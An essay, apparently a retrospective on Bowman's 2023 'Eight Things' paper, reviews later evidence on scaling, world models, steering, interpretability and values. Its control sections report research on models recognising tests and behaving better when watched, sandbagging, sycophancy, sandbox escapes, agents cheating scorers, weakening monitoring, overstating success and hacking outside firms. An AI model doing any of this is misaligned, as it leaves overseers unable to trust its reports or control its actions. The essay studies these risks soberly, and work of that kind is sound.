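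The o3 model is harder to reconcile with Bowman's account. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to strengthen reasoning that led to correct answers, and the model could write at length before answering. Besides its FrontierMath result, it raised the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, from 55% to 71.7%. More generally, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that training after pretraining can change performance substantially without more pretraining computation.

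The first claim still holds if taken literally. Bowman says that spending more is enough to make models better, which leaves room for new methods to improve them further. But a reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected most later gains to come from larger pretraining runs, and that expectation would have been a poor guide to progress in mathematics and programming.

According to MIT Sloan, researchers at MIT FutureTech have modelled the returns from added computing power and expect them to shrink until companies gain little advantage by scaling faster than their rivals. This is compatible with the scaling law above, because a model can keep improving even when the improvement no longer justifies its cost.

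### Do models represent the world?

Bowman's third claim is that language models often seem to learn and use internal representations of the outside world. In the clearest experiment he cites, *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the board or the rules.

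The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to determine from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was usually right. That alone wouldn't show that the model used the information, so they altered the activity to correspond to a different board. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board.

The result is persuasive, but Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and the model learned nothing else. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar in a general language model, Meta's Llama 2. They could estimate where places were on the globe from the model's activity as it processed their names.

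Other experiments suggest that such representations can be patchy. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost always gave valid directions, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from those directions contained streets that do not exist. The models also performed badly when detours were needed. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model that predicted planetary orbits well. When they adapted it to predict the forces involved, it did not recover Newton's law of gravity.

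Bowman wrote that the models of early 2023 formed representations "only weakly and sporadically", and he expected improvement with scale. These experiments fit his cautious wording. They also show that accurate predictions don't prove a model has a coherent picture of the world, because a collection of partial rules can predict well until something unusual happens.

### Better than people

Bowman's sixth claim is that a model trained to imitate human writing can do better than the people who wrote it. He gives two reasons. First, models learn from far more text than any person could read, so they can combine knowledge that no individual has. Second, developers also use reinforcement learning to reward good answers, and people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced. He compares this to the training of programs that play the board game Go better than any human.

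A footnote supporting the first reason understates how many words an adolescent has seen, though this doesn't affect the argument. It says that models see over 10,000 times more data than humans, and cites "tens of thousands of words" for an adolescent and over a trillion for a model. But a trillion divided by 10,000 is 100 million. That ratio is plausible, since a child who heard 20,000 words a day would reach 100 million at about age 14.

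In 2023 Bowman's evidence was modest. Models were better than people at guessing the next word, and they did some simple tasks more accurately than the people who had taught them. Much stronger evidence came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model cannot have copied the answer from human writing, because no human had found it.

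In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that public models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the models' "time horizon" had reached up to 27 hours. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. A long horizon alone is not evidence of superhuman ability, since a person who can do such a task may fail at it less often.

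The forecasting ability of AI models is less settled. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines a claim that they have caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test. By August 2026, no entrant with enough resolved questions had convincingly beaten the market price supplied with each question.

### One failure, one success

Bowman's eighth claim is that brief interactions with a model often mislead. A model may fail because of how a request is worded. In a 2022 study he cites, models solved whole categories of mathematics and reasoning problems once the researchers told them to "think step by step". A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so writing out the steps lets it do more. Anyone who tried only the plain question would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability. Reasoning models now write out such steps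 without being asked, but a poorly worded request can still make a model seem less capable than it is.

One success can mislead too, because the model may have memorised the answer or learned a shortcut that works only on similar questions. Rogers and Luccioni cite a study of three question-answering benchmarks in which about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training data. Writing new questions doesn't fully solve the problem, since they may resemble something the model has seen. Microsoft researchers who wrote their own tests concluded in 2023 that GPT-4 had a very advanced grasp of other people's beliefs, but at least two later studies reached the opposite conclusion.

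A sensible tester would therefore reword a question that the model gets wrong, and change the details of one that it gets right. Bowman goes further and says that positive results on well-designed measures are "much more reliable" than negative ones. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A tester can design a test to exclude known shortcuts but can't try every prompt, so after any negative result, a better prompt might still have succeeded.

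Much depends on whether a test is "well-designed", however, and an outsider often can't check a published score for leaked questions or selective reporting. Rogers's slides cite a finding that Meta tested 27 private versions of a model before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 scores will tend to be high partly by luck, even if every question on the test is good.

Negative results can also be stronger evidence than Bowman's comparison suggests. A researcher who tries many prompts, fine-tunes the model on examples of the task and still sees it fail has good evidence of a weakness in that model. Bowman accepts that the models of 2023 had what looked like systematic weaknesses, even in simple tasks such as handling negation. A failure under ordinary instructions also matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a model at work, even if an expert could have got the right answer from it.

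## The 2023 essay on control: steering, inner workings and values

Three of Bowman's eight claims concern how far developers in 2023 could get a capable model to use its abilities as intended. He says they had no reliable technique for steering a model (claim 4) and could not explain its inner workings (claim 5), but could largely choose the values it expressed (claim 7).

### Three ways to steer a model

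In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman describes three ways to steer a language model. The simplest is prompting. Since a pretrained model only continues text, someone who wants a translation can type "The translation of 'cat' in French is" and let the model finish the sentence. The other two methods fine-tune the model, using either good human demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning) or people's judgments of the model's answers (reinforcement learning from feedback).

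None of these methods lets developers guarantee what a model will do in situations that their prompts, demonstrations and judgments didn't cover, because many different rules fit the same examples. If people reward a model for true answers but can check only some of its claims, a model that tells the truth only when someone is likely to check earns the same reward as one that always tells the truth. Bowman warns that such training could make a model look more trustworthy than it is.

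Bowman adds that developers can't even make a model *try* to behave well within the limits of its skills. More legal knowledge would help a model that gives bad legal advice because it lacks that knowledge, but not one that has it and still tells users what they want to hear.

### Why greater ability cuts both ways

Bowman thinks the problem gets easier in one way as models improve, because a model with a better grasp of human language and concepts is more likely to learn the general rule its developers had in mind. Many steering methods do work better on larger models, at least for simple tasks.

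But a more capable model can also better recognise the circumstances in which it is trained. This makes it more likely to learn to behave as expected in exactly those circumstances and to act competently but unexpectedly in others.

His two examples, sycophancy and sandbagging, come from a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues. Sycophancy is answering subjective questions in a way that flatters the user's stated beliefs. Sandbagging, as Bowman uses the word, is endorsing common misconceptions more often when the user seems less educated. (Researchers now more often use it for a model that deliberately does worse on a test than it could.) In both cases the answer depends on who seems to be asking, so well-educated testers could see better answers than many customers get. Bowman thinks such problems probably contributed to the bizarre, manipulative behaviour of early versions of Bing Chat, which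 Microsoft had tested extensively before launch.

### Misbehaviour in 2026

Anthropic's test results for Claude Mythos 5.2 fit both halves of this argument. According to a November 2026 article on the security news site Help Net Security, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models did, which the company says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

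An earlier case comes close to directly demonstrating what Bowman described in 2023. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by researchers at Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

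Results also differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by fooling the scoring system instead of doing the job. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google had released six days earlier, in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates were all for models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

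This spread suggests that steering can work, since some developers evidently can make cheating rare, at least on these tasks. But even the best model sometimes cheated, which is consistent with Bowman's claim 4, that developers cannot guarantee good behaviour. Results also depend on the test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models cybersecurity tests, and all of them took banned shortcuts without being told to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked about it afterwards, the models described this as wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

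Bowman has since worked on measuring this problem for his employer, Anthropic. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026 the company had raised its rating of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its 5.1 models attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

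METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the case for the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says the company made no redactions and the review's conclusions did not change.

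If METR is right, progress in steering has done little to keep the risk low, and the risk may rise as models improve. Claim 4 has therefore held up well, although developers can now do much more to make misbehaviour rare than they could in 2023.

### What the extinction survey found

Bowman reports that some experts expect future models to fail more dramatically, and even to manipulate people to gain power. To show that such concerns are fairly common, he cites a survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. He says most of the 738 respondents put the chance of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" above 10%.

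That is not quite what the survey found. AI Impacts, the research group that ran it in 2022, put this question to only some of the respondents. The median of the 162 answers was 10%, so at most half of them can have been higher. The question also covered a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, as well as extinction.

The survey's estimates are also rough. Another group of respondents, asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of *any* kind, gave a median probability of 5%. The broader outcome can't be less likely than the narrower one, so either the two groups happened to differ or the wording affected their answers. About 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. The survey doesn't support the word "majority", but it still supports Bowman's broader point that many researchers took the risk seriously.

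### Looking inside the models

If developers can't rely on a model's behaviour in tests, they might try to examine how the model produces it. A neural network computes with activations, which are numbers that its components pass to one another. In early 2023, researchers had coarse tools for checking whether activations represented a few specific kinds of information, such as colours or the state of a game board. But they had no satisfactory way to identify what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an answer.

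Bowman also warned that some techniques which seemed to explain a model's behaviour had later turned out to be severely misleading. He said that asking the model to explain itself was no better, because the reasoning it writes out doesn't reliably match the process it uses to reach its answer.

Two years later, researchers could follow parts of that process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered individual prompts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas, then used it to arrive at the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. As in the Othello experiment, the change shows that the model used the representation. But the method gave the researchers satisfying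 insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

By then, some researchers doubted that a complete explanation was the right goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to fully understand a model's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable parts, but now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people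 who monitor only what it writes may miss more.

Tools for reading a model's internal activity have improved since then. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the "Jacobian lens", a technique for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. That October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Anthropic already monitors its models using tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools aren't reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

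In his fifth claim, Bowman says that because a model has hundreds of billions of connections, any attempt at a precise explanation of its behaviour is "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand". The retreat of two leading teams from full explanations is consistent with that, but the number of connections doesn't prove it. A room contains far more air molecules than a language model has connections, yet temperature and pressure describe the air well enough for most purposes. A language model might also have a simpler, higher-level description, though nobody has found one that covers everything it does.

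More importantly, people often don't need a complete explanation. Anthropic's researchers didn't know how the rest of Sonnet 4.5 worked, but they learned that it was recognising its tests. Bowman was right that experts couldn't interpret these models in 2023, and they still can't fully, but the word "doomed" made the subject sound less promising than it was.

### Whose values?

Bowman's seventh claim, which is more optimistic, is that developers can considerably change the values a model expresses. A model that has only been pretrained tends to express the values in its training text, both in what it says outright and in the biases behind its writing. In some cases, showing a model more examples of unwanted behaviour in pretraining even makes it easier to train the model to avoid that behaviour later.

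When developers use human feedback, the resulting values are spread across thousands of small judgments by the people who rate answers, and nobody writes them down in full. In 2022 Anthropic researchers published an alternative called constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, the constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. These choices replace many of the human ratings in reinforcement learning.

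A written constitution saves labour and gives outsiders a text to argue about. Bowman imagined standards bodies collecting views on how AI systems should behave and turning those views into constitutions that developers would be encouraged or required to adopt.

Anthropic tried a small version of this in October 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow, turned their answers into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. In March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial models, though the company itself decided which principle to adopt. Anthropic has also hired people to do such work in-house. For example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining the company to help design Claude's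 character and constitution. He explains his reasons in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

Governments can also set the values of AI systems, with or without consulting the public. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". Bowman was right that these techniques are open to outside influence, but whether that influence is welcome depends on who has it.

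Bowman's claim that developers can choose a model's values (claim 7) is consistent with his claim that they can't reliably steer it (claim 4), because developers can change how a model usually behaves without being able to guarantee what it will do in a particular case. For instance, training might make racist remarks a hundred times rarer without enabling anyone to predict when the next one will appear.

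Claude's constitution, for example, currently says the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Yet when Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits, it judged that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Some of the affected choices may be harmless. Still, a standards body that wrote a constitution would face the same difficulty, because it would have to test whether a model followed the text.

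### How the forecasts turned out

Bowman ends the essay with several predictions, which he calls more speculative than the eight claims. He gives them no dates or thresholds, so they are easier to meet than the benchmark forecasts he discusses elsewhere.

Bowman expected models to invent fewer false claims, because experiments suggested that their internal states often distinguish true statements from false ones. Progress has been uneven. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of questions in a test about public figures, about twice the rate of the older o1. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5, with web search, was about 45% less likely than GPT-4o to make a factual error in typical ChatGPT use. OpenAI made both measurements itself, but the later one covers a much wider range of questions and supports his forecast.

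He also expected explicit bias to decline, while noting in a footnote that openly racist output is only part of the problem. An August 2024 *Nature* study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues supports both points. When the researchers asked language models directly about African Americans, the newer models gave mostly positive descriptions. When the researchers showed the models text in African American English, without mentioning race, the models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and more often recommended convicting them of crimes. Training on human feedback had reduced the models' open prejudice but not their hidden bias against speakers of the dialect.

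His forecast about agents, models that carry out open-ended tasks on their own, has clearly come true. He expected companies to use them early in software engineering, where results are easy to measure and rules are fairly flexible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), a study by the research group Transluce, reports that by August 2026 coding agents were writing a large and growing share of production code. In a public collection of real coding sessions, agents seriously weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission in 1.9% of sessions, and seriously overstated their success in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Bowman had worried about agents that remain effective while strategically pursuing the wrong goal. Most of the behavior Transluce counted is less alarming, but it occurred during ordinary work,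 when the models had little reason to suspect a test.

Bowman predicted that developers would keep being surprised by their own systems. In August 2026, *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into outside companies from supposedly secure internal environments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Bowman had mainly expected developers to overlook a model's capabilities, as with GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning, but in these incidents they also failed to anticipate how the agents would behave.

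Finally, he expected a rapidly growing range of risks. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company offers the model in that form only to vetted users. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devoted more than 60 pages to the danger that its models might act against people's intentions when the stakes are high. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.
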